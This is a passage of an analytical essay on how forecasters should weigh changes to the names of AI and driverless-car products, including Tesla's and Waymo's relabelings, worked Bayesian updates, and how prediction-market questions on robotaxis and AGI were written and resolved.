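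Wen and Guo tested the detector on 1,247 company-quarters in which Chinese regulators had confirmed violations, and it found 89.1% of them. They also report that 81.2% of its alarms in this test were correct. False alarms are possible only if the test included innocent companies, and Wen and Guo do not describe any, so the 81.2% is harder to interpret than the 89.1%. The paper is also inconsistent about the system's lead over its closest multimedia rival, which is 11.3 points in the abstract and 14 in the results table.

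In a separate, more practical trial with 14 regulatory analysts, those who received the detector's evidence reports found 28 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43% faster. This supports using the system to help people decide which claims to investigate, as Wen and Guo recommend.

In the errors that Wen and Guo analysed, 41% of the false alarms were young companies with sincere ambitions but little to show for them yet. On a single day, such a company can look just like one that is bluffing, so a forecaster may have to wait and see what each one builds to tell them apart.

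### Switched outcomes and dot-com names

Medicine has a closer parallel to redefinition. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. If they later report a different outcome without saying so, an unsuccessful treatment can look successful.

The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared the outcomes in 67 published reports with those the researchers had specified in advance. On average, each report correctly presented 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters, typically after about three months.

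COMPare measured how common silent switching is. In an earlier study, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) could judge the effect of a discrepancy in 23 trials, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result. The sample is small, but it supports extra suspicion when someone changes the definition of success after seeing the results. Both teams could detect the changes only because trials have public registers with dated entries. AI products have no similar register, so a forecaster has to save the pages.

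*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that adopted "dotcom" names between June 1998 and July 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares returned about 74 percentage points more than expected. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet. Cooper and colleagues found no later reversal, but the last name changes in their sample came eight months before the market peaked.

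In a 2005 follow-up, Cooper and another group of colleagues found that, after the crash, companies that removed "dotcom" from their names gained about 64% over the 60 days around the announcement. Because investors had rewarded companies both for adding the word and, later, for dropping it, a jump in a company's share price after it adds "AI" or "agent" to a name is poor evidence that its technology works.

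### The missing study

None of this research tests whether relabeling an AI product predicts what the company later delivers, and such a study may not exist yet. Wen and Guo compare claims with evidence from around the same time, while Karasan follows the wording of filings without checking the technology behind it. *Lazy Prices* follows companies over time, but it measures their profits and share prices.

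A useful study would start from a list of products as they stood on a fixed date, including those whose labels never changed, because a sample of only famous relabelings would consist mostly of well-known failures. The researchers would write down in advance what would count as delivering on each original label, and they would separate forced label changes from voluntary ones. People who did not know about the label changes would then judge whether each product had delivered.

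Such a study would also need many products. Suppose 60% of products with unchanged labels eventually lived up to them, compared with 40% of products whose labels the company had weakened. Researchers would need roughly 100 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Tesla's history provides only a handful of changes, most of them about the same software.

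## How far a label change should move a forecast

Without a study of how AI products fare after a relabeling, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each label change based on its probable cause.

### Six causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | What would point to it | Usual effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The system fell short | The company postpones or drops the promised ability, and no order or rival explains the timing | Down |
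| A regulator compelled the change | A published order or condition of approval; the old name survives where the regulator has no power | Slightly down |
| A competitor had blurred the word | The new word claims at least as much as the old one, and the service continues as before | Little or none |
| The company simplified its product line | Several names or packages merge on the same day, often with new prices | Little or none |
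| Fashion favoured a new word | Many unrelated companies adopt the word within months, without new features | None |
| The system outgrew its old name | Independent tests improve before the change, and the company accepts more responsibility | Up |

Comparing countries or states often helps show why a label changed. For example, California's order against "Autopilot" cannot by itself explain what Tesla did in other states, where its wish to sell more subscriptions is a better explanation.

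Fashion and real improvement are harder to tell apart, because both can lead companies to choose a more ambitious name. The best test is to give the product the same tasks before and after the name change. Salesforce's Einstein Copilot, for example, worked the same before and after users saw its new name.

A company's own explanation for a label change deserves some weight, but a company in trouble would rather blame a regulator or a rival than itself. The explanation is more convincing when the company's later behaviour fits it.

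### Why Waymo gave up "self-driving"

In January 2021 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced that it would stop calling its technology "self-driving" and call it "fully autonomous" instead. *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* explains that some carmakers were using "self-driving" for driver assistance, which could lead people to take their hands off the wheel when they should not. Waymo wanted a term that set its own cars apart, and it renamed its public education campaign "Let's Talk Autonomous Driving".

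Waymo did not name the carmakers. Engadget's *Waymo will no longer use the term 'self-driving' to describe its tech* suggested Tesla as one company the criticism could apply to, and pointed out that Waymo also had a branding problem. In a recent survey, 48% of Americans had said they would never get into a fully autonomous taxi.

There is good evidence that the meaning of "self-driving" had blurred. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *“Self-Driving” Means Self-Driving*, documents wide agreement among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that a car is "self-driving" only if its user is free to stop watching the road. Fernández Llorca found that people use the word much more loosely. If both are right, specialists agreed on a strict meaning, but the public could no longer rely on the word being used that way.

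Waymo's new term was also at least as strong as the old one, and the company had opened its driverless service to the public the year before. A forecaster who treated the removal of "self-driving" from Waymo's website as a retreat would have lowered their forecast shortly before the company grew greatly.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, as Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many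 of the miles may have been driven by versions of the system that are no longer in use.

Waymo has also had serious setbacks. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, paused them nationwide in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo again paused freeway rides in all its markets. It said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

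Waymo had to withdraw a service twice in 2026, and it did not change its name for the technology either time. Someone who watched only its labels would have missed both withdrawals, but would have seen a warning in 2021, when the company was doing well.

The newer term also has critics. Reimer prefers to call Waymo's cars "highly automated" rather than "autonomous", because remote staff help them when they get stuck. The objection is more about the impression the word gives than the level of automation, since SAE International allows a Level 4 car to receive remote advice.

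### Bayes' rule and the size of the change

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability after seeing new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it will not. A 30% chance corresponds to odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a company has promised a car that needs no supervision by a certain date, and a forecaster gives it a 30% chance of delivering on time. The company then adds "Supervised" to the product's name without outside pressure. The forecaster estimates a 15% chance that the company would do this if the project were on track and a 60% chance if it were behind. These numbers are illustrative.

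The likelihood ratio is 0.15 / 0.60, or 0.25, so the new odds are 0.43 × 0.25, or about 0.107. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.107 / 1.107, or about 10%.

Now suppose a regulator ordered the change. The probability of a relabeling might be 0.8 if the project is on track and 0.9 if it is behind, because most companies obey an order whatever the state of their software, but a company that expects to deliver soon has slightly more reason to fight it. The ratio is about 0.89, and the chance of delivery falls only to about 28%.

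| Chance of delivery before the change | After a voluntary qualifier | After a compelled qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 9% |
| 30% | 10% | 28% |
| 60% | 27% | 57% |
| 90% | 69% | 89% |

The example of a compelled label change leaves out the regulator's reasons. If regulators act mostly against systems that fall far short of what their names imply, an order to change the label is evidence about the system, and the forecaster needs to estimate the order's weight separately.

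The cause is often unclear, as with Tesla's new European name. Suppose there was an even chance of a compelled change whether or not the project was on track. The forecaster should then average the probabilities, not the ratios. The probability of the change is (0.8 + 0.15) / 2, or 0.475, if the project is on track and (0.9 + 0.60) / 2, or 0.75, if it is behind. The ratio of these is 0.63, which lowers the chance of delivery from 30% to 21%.

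How far a label change should lower a forecast depends partly on how often a healthy company would make the same change, which is easy to overlook when thinking about how a failing one would behave. Successful companies may also change a label because of lawyers, rivals or fashion. If the probability of a voluntary qualifier were 0.45 for a project on track, instead of 0.15, the chance of delivery would fall only to 24%.

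An unchanged label is also evidence. If the original probabilities cover one year, the probability of a year without a qualifier is 0.85 for a project on track and 0.40 for one that is behind. Such a year raises the chance of delivery from 30% to 48%. One month without a qualifier would raise it very little, because even a struggling company rarely changes a label in a given month. A forecaster who marks a company down for every qualifier but never marks it up for keeping its label will become too pessimistic.

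### Correcting a developer's dates

The starting probability matters as much as the ratio, and a developer's own dates are a poor guide to it. One way to correct them is to use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial from the record so far:

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

Every year since 2018, Musk has promised unsupervised driving by the end of the year, according to Electrek. Customers still had to supervise their cars at the end of 2025, so he had missed all eight dates. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next promise a (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 1 in 10, chance of being met.

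This can mislead, because the rule assumes that trials are independent and that the chance of success never changes. Tesla's eight misses came from one long project, so a single misjudgement of how hard the problem was could explain them all. The software also improved over those years, so the chance of success probably rose. A comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong essay, makes the same objection to using the rule for AI.

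The essay focuses more on the opposite error. Before the first trial, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success, which is far too high for most difficult inventions. The remedy is to add a number, M, to the denominator, chosen by looking at comparable projects. If Tesla's chance in the first year should have been 10%, M is 8, and the chance after eight misses is 1 / (8 + 8 + 2), or about 6%. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a similar method for forecasting AGI, in which each calendar year is a trial and the forecaster chooses the first trial's probability of success.

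The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquakes for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and calculates a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that avoids the problem. After T years without a success, the chance of at least one in the next t years is t / (T + t). For Tesla this gives 1/9, or 11%, for the next year and 50% for the next eight years.

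These formulas leave out technical progress, so they are only a starting point. For instance, Tesla's robotaxis now carry passengers without a supervisor inside. A forecaster might judge that such a fleet is three times as likely to exist if customers' cars are a year away from driving themselves than if they are not. Bayes' rule would then raise the forecaster's probability that customers' cars are a year away from 10% to 25%.

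It would be a mistake to apply the 1 in 10 from Musk's yearly promises of full autonomy to a narrow event a few weeks away. In January 2026 he said Cybercab production would begin in April, and it did, although slowly. In June 2025 a Tesla drove itself from the factory to a customer's home by the date he had given.

When a developer eventually delivers, the length of the delay is more useful than the number of missed dates. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have robotaxis on the road the following year, at most 20 months away. Tesla first carried passengers without an employee in the car in January 2026, after 81 months, about four times as long. In October 2026 Tesla said that owners' cars would begin to drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, at most eight months away. Multiplying those eight months by four gives a date around the middle of 2029. But one delay is weak evidence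 for a forecast, and delays may shrink as less work remains.

### Counting the same news twice

A company that misses a date often rewrites its product page as a result. A forecaster who treated the missed date and the new wording as independent evidence would then exaggerate the bad news.

Suppose the company in the earlier example misses an interim target. A miss has a probability of 0.4 if the company will still deliver on time and 0.9 if it will not, so the chance of on-time delivery falls from 30% to 16%. The company then adds its qualifier. Applying the ratio of 0.25 as well would bring the chance below 5%, but that ratio was for a forecaster who did not know about the missed target.

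The forecaster now needs to know how likely the company was to add the qualifier after missing the target. If that probability is 0.7 whether or not the company will still deliver on time, the ratio is 1 and the chance of on-time delivery stays at 16%. If the probability is 0.5 when the company will deliver on time and 0.7 when it will not, the chance falls to 12%.

A forecaster can make the same error with the starting probability. One who used eight missed dates to arrive at 1 in 10 should not lower the figure again because of them. Several changes or reports that come from one decision also count only once. Tesla changed its name for the software on its Spanish, German, Swedish and Dutch websites in October 2026, but this was one decision, however many journalists wrote about it.

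### A product, a company and a whole field

We may learn little about a company from evidence about one of its products, and less about everyone else. In October 2026 Musk declared victory over Waymo after Tesla's robotaxis had driven more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally. Tesla's lead in Austin was real but a poor measure of which company was ahead overall. Neither comparison shows how fast driverless transport as a whole was growing.

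A label change by one company can matter much less for a forecast about the whole field than for a forecast about that company. Suppose five companies each have an independent 30% chance of selling a car that needs no supervision by a certain date. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If one company then adds a voluntary qualifier and its chance falls to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only to 78%.

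The companies' chances are linked, so the forecaster has to ask whether they face the same obstacle. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar. If Tesla weakened a claim because cameras alone could not detect the car's surroundings well enough, that would be little reason to doubt Waymo. If the cause were rare events that every driving system handles badly, the forecast for the whole field should fall further.

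Retreats by several companies deserve more weight than a retreat by one, unless they share an outside cause. BMW and Mercedes-Benz withdrew Level 3 within months of each other, but both doubted its commercial value, so the withdrawals are weaker evidence of a shared technical problem than they might appear.

A company that has quietly loosened one definition may also have loosened others, so its mileage totals and safety figures deserve a closer reading, even for products whose names have not changed.

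### Why the label is often the last thing to change

Engineers see a system's failures first, then test drivers and early customers. The company changes the label only after executives accept the bad news and decide that the old wording has become a liability.

Research on company disclosures suggests that this delay is partly deliberate. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) reasoned that if managers release good news early but save up bad news, share prices should react more strongly to the bad news when it appears. They found this pattern and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. The Stanford GSB article *Peter DeMarzo*, about research he co-wrote, reports that managers also tend to hold back negative information until there is widespread bad news in the media.

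These findings concern financial news, but companies have even more freedom over when they rename a product. The date of a label change is therefore a poor guide to when the problem began. By March 2021, Tesla had told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its Full Self-Driving software was not capable of autonomous driving, but it didn't add "Supervised" to the name until three years later. A forecaster who had read Tesla's correspondence with the department would have learned little from the new name.

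Good direct measurements can make a label change redundant. If a forecaster already knows how often a driver must intervene, and on which roads, a new name is about equally probable whether or not the company will meet its deadline, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. For Waymo, the number of driverless rides, the crash rate and the roads regulators allow it to use are more informative than the choice between "self-driving" and "autonomous".

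Labels matter more when such measurements are missing or selective. Business agents, for example, run inside their customers' companies, so outsiders cannot count their mistakes. In such cases, even a late change in wording may be the first public sign of a problem.

### Cheap talk and costly retreat

A sceptic could object that marketers choose product names to attract buyers, so neither the names nor changes to them are evidence about the technology. Economists call statements that do not directly affect anyone's payoff "cheap talk", and have worked out when such statements can be informative.

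Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, whose employer wants to put her in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and her employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays more, she will claim high ability either way and her employer will learn nothing from the claim. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states the general result that cheap talk cannot convey any information when the speaker always wants the same response from the listener.

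A carmaker is much like Sally in the second case. It wants buyers to believe in its software whether or not the software works, so the sceptic is right that an ambitious name by itself should hardly move a forecast.

Withdrawing the name can be more informative than adopting it. Farrell and Rabin point out that sensible listeners ask why a speaker would want them to believe something. A company has an obvious reason to call its product "Full Self-Driving", especially if it can charge up to $15,000 for the package. Weakening the claim would lose sales whether or not the company expects to deliver within a year, but if it does not expect to deliver, it would also reduce the risk of refunds and lawsuits. A company that is behind is therefore more likely to weaken its claim voluntarily.

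Studies of managers' published profit forecasts support this reply. *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (Hutton, Miller and Skinner, 2003) found that bad-news forecasts were always informative to investors, while good-news forecasts were informative only when managers added statements that others could check. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) found that the immediate reaction of share prices depended on managers' likely bias when the news was good, but not when it was bad. Investors apparently discount good news according to the manager's likely bias and take bad news closer to face value.

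A modest claim can still be strategic. Rogers and Stocken also found that, when bias was hard to detect, companies in industries with few competitors made more pessimistic forecasts than other companies, possibly to avoid attracting new rivals.

A company may also lose very little by retreating from a claim. Tesla's modest European name came out of talks that won Germany's support for approval across the EU, which could be worth far more than the old name. Musk's pay award counts subscriptions whatever the product is called. In the experiment on AI washing, false boasts about AI did not affect consumers' opinion of a company, so withdrawing such boasts may lose few customers. Keeping a vague promise can also carry little legal risk. In September 2024 a US judge dismissed an investors' lawsuit over Musk's predictions after accepting Tesla's argument that they were "corporate puffery".

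The forecaster therefore has to estimate what the company gave up and what it gained. A ratio as low as 0.25 is reasonable when a company abandons a profitable claim unprompted and there are no good measurements of the system. If the new name helped the company enter a market, or if test results were already public, the ratio should be much closer to 1.

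## Writing and resolving forecasts when terms change meaning

Forecasting sites turn predictions into questions with a deadline and resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. If a question uses a company's term, the company may make the answer "yes" by applying that term to something weaker. The term may also be so vague that people who agree on every fact about the product still disagree about the answer.

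Tesla's robotaxi launch tested several such questions. On 22 June 2025 the company began giving rides in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat and an employee in the front passenger seat.

### Polymarket and the June launch

On the betting site Polymarket, people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 14 cents implies a chance of about 14%. Shares in a bet that Tesla would launch a driverless taxi service before July 2025 were at that price when Musk called the market a "money-making opportunity", according to Electrek's *Elon Musk said to bet on Tesla delivering Robotaxi in June*. A winning bet would have returned about seven times the stake. Bettors had traded less than $500,000 by then. The total reached $7.2 million by the last day of June, according to *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week* (Hetzner, 2025). Such totals can count the same share several times,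 so they overstate what bettors stood to lose.

The rules required a service that let a member of the public summon a Tesla that no human was actively controlling, on board or remotely. Someone could be in the car for emergencies, but not in the driver's seat or any other position from which they could take control. The rules excluded services open only to employees or invited testers, cars that delivered themselves from the factory, and the release of Full Self-Driving to private owners.

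This list anticipated most of what Tesla did that month. Tesla invited its first riders, many of them fans with large online followings. Later that week a car drove itself from the factory to its buyer, about half an hour away. Neither event counted, and on 30 June the price was 2% or less. One account had bought 420,000 shares for about $50,000, an average of 12 cents each. Another bettor lost $28,000 and put another $27,000 on a launch by the end of July. That bet also looked lost by the final trades, when "No" cost 99.9 cents, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket.

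Electrek also argued that the June launch did not count because the employee had a finger on a kill switch. This is less convincing, because the rules allowed a person on board for emergencies. The launch was disqualified anyway, because the rules banned invite-only services.

Tesla opened its app to the public in early September, according to OECD's *Tesla Opens Robotaxi App to Public Amid Safety and Regulatory Concerns* (2025). Around then, traders were paying 99.9 cents for "Yes" in a market with the same rules and a deadline of June 2026, according to Struct's records. Tesla still had employees in the cars, so the likely answer had changed mainly because Tesla had changed who could ride. Hetzner defends the original distinction by arguing that Tesla's central promise was to expand quickly, which a service for invited fans could not show. That is a good reason to ask about public access,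 but access is a business decision and only weak evidence of whether a car needs supervision.

Other questions about the same service set different conditions. On Manifold, *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* required at least Level 4 automation, while *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* (2025) required 10,000 rides.

| Question about Tesla | Main conditions | Outcome |
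|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, by 30 June 2025 | Open to the public; nobody positioned to take control | 2% or less on the last day |
| Polymarket, by 30 June 2026 | The same | "Yes" at 99.9 cents by about September 2025 |
| Manifold, by the end of June 2025 | Level 4 or higher; public rides without a safety driver | No |
| Manifold, by the end of 2025 | 10,000 rides with no human available as a backup | No |

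Read literally, the last condition would also exclude Waymo, because its remote staff are available to help. Strict wording, like loose wording, can therefore fail to capture what a forecast was meant to measure.

Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate* (2025) had the opposite weakness. It covered services using "Tesla autonomous vehicles" and was resolved using information "as reported by Tesla", so the count might have gone up by one if the company had called its supervised Bay Area cars autonomous.

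### A market on Level 4

Daniel Reeves asked on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, whether Tesla would launch Level 4 robotaxis, which need no human supervision or fallback, by the end of August 2025. He had predicted in *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis*, published in his newsletter AGI Friday, that Tesla would not manage it that summer. He was therefore judging a question on which he had taken a side, though he promised to ensure a fair resolution if he had a conflict of interest.

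Before the launch, Manifold's *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?* (2025) had eight rules, and traders put the chance of "Yes" at 14%. A backup driver in the driver's seat would mean "No", as would fixed routes or remote driving. A service confined to one neighbourhood could count if the area was big enough for a taxi to be useful. No rule covered an employee in the passenger seat, because nobody had expected one.

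By July, the chance had risen to 50% and Manifold's page had two more rules. Under one of them, a system would count as Level 2 if an employee had to watch the road constantly with a finger on a kill switch or emergency brake. This applied even if the employee never used it, because the car might have hit a child if one had run into the road.

A bettor objected that the car had to be above Level 3, because the employee could not take over the driving from the passenger seat. The SAE standard does not allow fractional levels, so that would make it Level 4. Reeves replied that the same reasoning could make it Level 2, because someone might still have to watch the road. His reply is closer to the standard, under which a person with only a stop button can be doing part of the driving task.

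The page eventually had 14 numbered rules and a series of dated updates. Reeves also changed the title to *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (Manifold, 2025), which makes the question about a judgement made with hindsight.

| Date | Addition |
|---|---|
| Later in 2025 | "No" if employees are still on board a year after launch |
| Later in 2025 | Presumed "No" if remote operation and interventions are still undisclosed by 22 June 2026 |
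| November 2025 | Miles with an empty driver's seat should grow roughly exponentially (tentative) |
| January 2026 | A button that brakes immediately suggests supervision; one that requests a safe stop does not |
| February 2026 | The cars must be at least as safe as human drivers |

The updates are AI-written summaries of Reeves's comments, and they appear below an instruction to ignore automatic clarifications, so a bettor could reasonably have wondered which text was binding.

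The rule on stop buttons was a sensible clarification, and Reeves applied it to Waymo too. The safety rule was a bigger change. Reeves said he had assumed it all along, but the SAE standard has no such requirement, because its levels don't rate how well a system drives. He wanted to know whether Tesla had caught up with Waymo, and "Level 4" was an imprecise way to ask that, so someone who had studied the standard could have bet on "Yes" for good reasons and lost.

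The price was 11% in April 2026, with the market still open. Reeves could not explain how the driver's seats had been empty for ten months. He suggested that Tesla might be supervising the cars remotely, driving so few miles that a serious crash was unlikely, or using better software than it had released.

New evidence in May was more favourable to Tesla. AGI Friday's *Teslapologetics* (2026) cites letters from the companies to US Senator Edward Markey. Reeves concluded from them that nobody was monitoring the robotaxis remotely in real time. Remote staff could drive a stopped car, but at no more than 10 mph. Reeves also reviewed 17 incidents over about two million miles and judged the robotaxi to be at fault in five or six, about once every 330,000 to 400,000 miles. He estimates that human drivers cause an accident every 100,000 to 500,000 miles.

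A "Yes" required Tesla to have met the standard by August 2025, and these findings did not show that it had. In November 2025, Musk said Tesla was still "on the cusp" of solving unsupervised driving, which Reeves read as an admission that it had not solved it by August. *Tesla’s Robotaxi Turns 1. Here’s How Far It’s Actually Come* (Tesla North, 2026) reports that Tesla had removed the employees from the front seats by the first anniversary of the launch. The rule about employees therefore no longer decided the market, but the rule about disclosure still supported "No". According to the Miami Herald (2026), Markey said every company had refused to reveal how often its vehicles needed remote help.

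Reeves had allowed for the chance that the evidence would never become clear, in which case he could delay the decision or settle the market at a probability instead of a yes or no. Settling at a probability is fairer than forcing an answer, but it tests forecasters' judgement poorly because the result is somebody's estimate.

### Driving questions on Metaculus

Metaculus collects forecasts without bets. At the end of 2015, the user zavaindar (2015) asked in *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* whether such cars would arrive within about two years. The 198 forecasters put the chance at 35%, and the question resolved "No" in January 2018. That single result does not show that 35% was too high, since events with that probability should fail to happen about two times in three.

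Forecasting closed in March 2016, seven months before Tesla announced its "full self-driving hardware". If the question had asked whether a carmaker would sell "full self-driving" by 2018, Tesla's marketing might have been enough to resolve it as "Yes".

In March 2020, Metaculus used the SAE levels instead in *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed*, asking when each would be "developed and commercially available". A listing beside zavaindar's question gives 20 October 2020 for Level 4, 15 April 2021 for Level 3 and 4 August 2029 for Level 5. The date for Level 4 can precede the date for Level 3 because the levels need not be reached in order.

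The Level 4 date is the month Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area, so a taxi service in part of one metropolitan area seems to have been enough. That is fair, because Level 4 allows a narrow operational design domain and passengers can buy rides. But many people would take "commercially available" to mean a car they could own, or at least a service in their own city. Someone who saw only the date might conclude that driverless cars became widely available in 2020. A better question would have named the number of cities, the size of the service area and whether customers had to be able to buy the car.

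### When sceptics keep the old meaning

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on his blog on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every January since. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo's passengers can already choose where they are picked up and dropped off.

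Brooks has since written that "self-driving" has changed meaning. In 2018, he says, it meant a car that needed no human input once it had a destination. Now it means a car with nobody in the driver's seat, which remote staff may sometimes help. His prediction still stands under the older meaning, but Waymo met the newer one years earlier than he predicted. Brooks's scorecard has a separate category for results that differ from what was promised, which at least avoids having to mark such cases "right" or "wrong".

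One objection is that a sceptic can always find some difference between what was promised and what was delivered, and so never has to admit a mistake. Remote help is a convenient difference for the sceptic to cite, especially since the SAE standard allows remote advice at Level 4.

Brooks can fairly reply that he is holding the industry to the meaning its own promises relied on, not moving the goalposts. A fleet that needs many remote helpers also costs more to run than one that needs none. But his reply works only to the extent that the older meaning was clear when he made the prediction. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and forecasters could similarly count an unstated condition against the sceptic who left it out and a vague product name against the company. They could also publish the score under both meanings so that readers can judge for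 themselves.

Reeves faced the same charge. When Tesla began rides without an employee on board in January 2026, he conceded in AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?* that he seemed to be moving the goalposts. He did move them in one respect, because he had predicted that Tesla would not reach Level 4 without lidar, then gave himself "retroactive wiggle room" by adding that another year or so of general AI progress might be enough.

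But he also admitted that the June launch had surprised him, and he said in advance that he would update his view substantially if the distance between safety interventions rose to 100,000 miles. Owners' reports at the time suggested at most 13,000. By May 2026 he had concluded that the latest software on recent cars was effectively between Levels 3 and 4, despite having friends at Waymo and strongly disliking Musk. He relied partly on the robotaxis' crash record, which was not the test he had named. Even so, a sceptic who was only protecting an earlier prediction would have had little reason to state that conclusion.

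### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether the work includes physical labour. An AI that could do nearly all office work but could not repair a pipe might meet the definition under some readings but not others.

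The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. A narrow but very lucrative product could meet that definition, and a more general system could fall short of it if competition kept prices low. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which left forecasters to predict how the panel would interpret the term.

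OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". In August he said AGI was "not a super useful term". The answer to a forecasting question about when OpenAI will announce AGI therefore depends partly on the company's contracts and publicity.

Metaculus avoids this by writing its own definitions. Its best-known question on general AI requires one system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many academic subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car. A question about "weakly general" AI has easier criteria, with no robotics task. The forecast dates can differ by years for that reason alone, and neither is a forecast of when AI will meet OpenAI's definition.

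Fixed tests can also become outdated. A system may pass because its developer trained it specifically for the test, or fail for a trivial reason even after becoming far more capable. When this happens, a forecaster should start a new question with better tests and leave the old one open under its original rules.

### A question that survives a new name

A good forecasting question about a product describes what an outsider could observe if the product worked. Manifold's *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* nearly does this. A ride counts only if it covers more than a trivial distance, does not run on a fixed track, and has nobody inside operating the controls or watching the road ready to intervene. These conditions don't cover remote driving, so a careful writer would add one that does.

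A forum post in *Predictions in mobility technology* also sets thresholds for scale. Its author predicted that by 21 June 2026 Tesla would not yet have 50 robotaxis in Austin carrying the general public for fares, with no employee on board, in an area of at least 35 square miles. The answer does not depend on the names Tesla uses on its website.

The same approach works for "Will company X release a fully autonomous agent?" That question would resolve "Yes" if X gave the name to a chatbot, and might never resolve if X called a highly capable system an "assistant". A better version asks whether, by 31 December 2027, company X will sell a product under any name that meets these conditions:

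| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Tasks | An evaluator independent of X gives the product 50 unpublished office tasks that each took a skilled person 20 to 40 hours. Experts who do not know who did the work accept at least 40 of the results. |
| Human intervention | After the first instruction, nobody plans, corrects or completes any of the work, including X's staff and contractors. The user may sign in to accounts and approve payments, but not give advice. |
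| Access | Any US business can buy the product without an invitation and start using it within seven days. The evaluator tests the version on sale. |
| Scale | At least 1,000 businesses have paid for it and used it in each of three consecutive months. |
| Evidence | The evaluator publishes the results and the record of interventions, and an outside auditor confirms the customer numbers and that no hidden staff did the work. Without this evidence by 31 March 2028, the answer is "No". |

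The tasks are long because a question about one-hour tasks would reveal little about future progress. The access condition also makes testing easier, since the evaluator can buy the product like any other customer.

The numbers are a matter of judgement, and luck can still affect the result. A product that succeeds 75% of the time would have about a 26% chance of completing at least 40 of 50 tasks if its successes were independent. The writer could use more tasks, or ask forecasters to predict the exact score as well.

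Under the final rule, the question resolves "No" for a secretive company even if its product works. The question therefore measures what X has demonstrated publicly, which may be less than what it can do. Relying on the company's own account instead could let its choice of words decide the answer again.

Requiring several conditions also makes a "Yes" less likely for reasons unrelated to ability. If the tasks, intervention, access and scale conditions each had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 41%. Forecasters should therefore give a probability for each condition as well as for the whole question. If X then built a capable agent but sold it only to invited customers, the separate results would show that the agent met the tasks and intervention conditions but not the access condition.

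## How regulators treat the names of driving systems

Regulators restrict the names of driving systems because they fear that drivers will trust a car too much. Many drivers form their first impression of a system from the name its maker gives it, whereas forecasters can write questions that don't depend on a product's name.

### How names affect drivers

In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers. Interviewers gave them the names of Level 2 systems, without mentioning the carmakers or describing what the systems did, and asked what would be safe while using them. For "Autopilot", 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other names ("Super Cruise", "ProPILOT Assist", "Driving Assistant Plus" and "Traffic Jam Assist"). About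 6% thought they could safely nap while using "Autopilot", roughly twice the share for the others.

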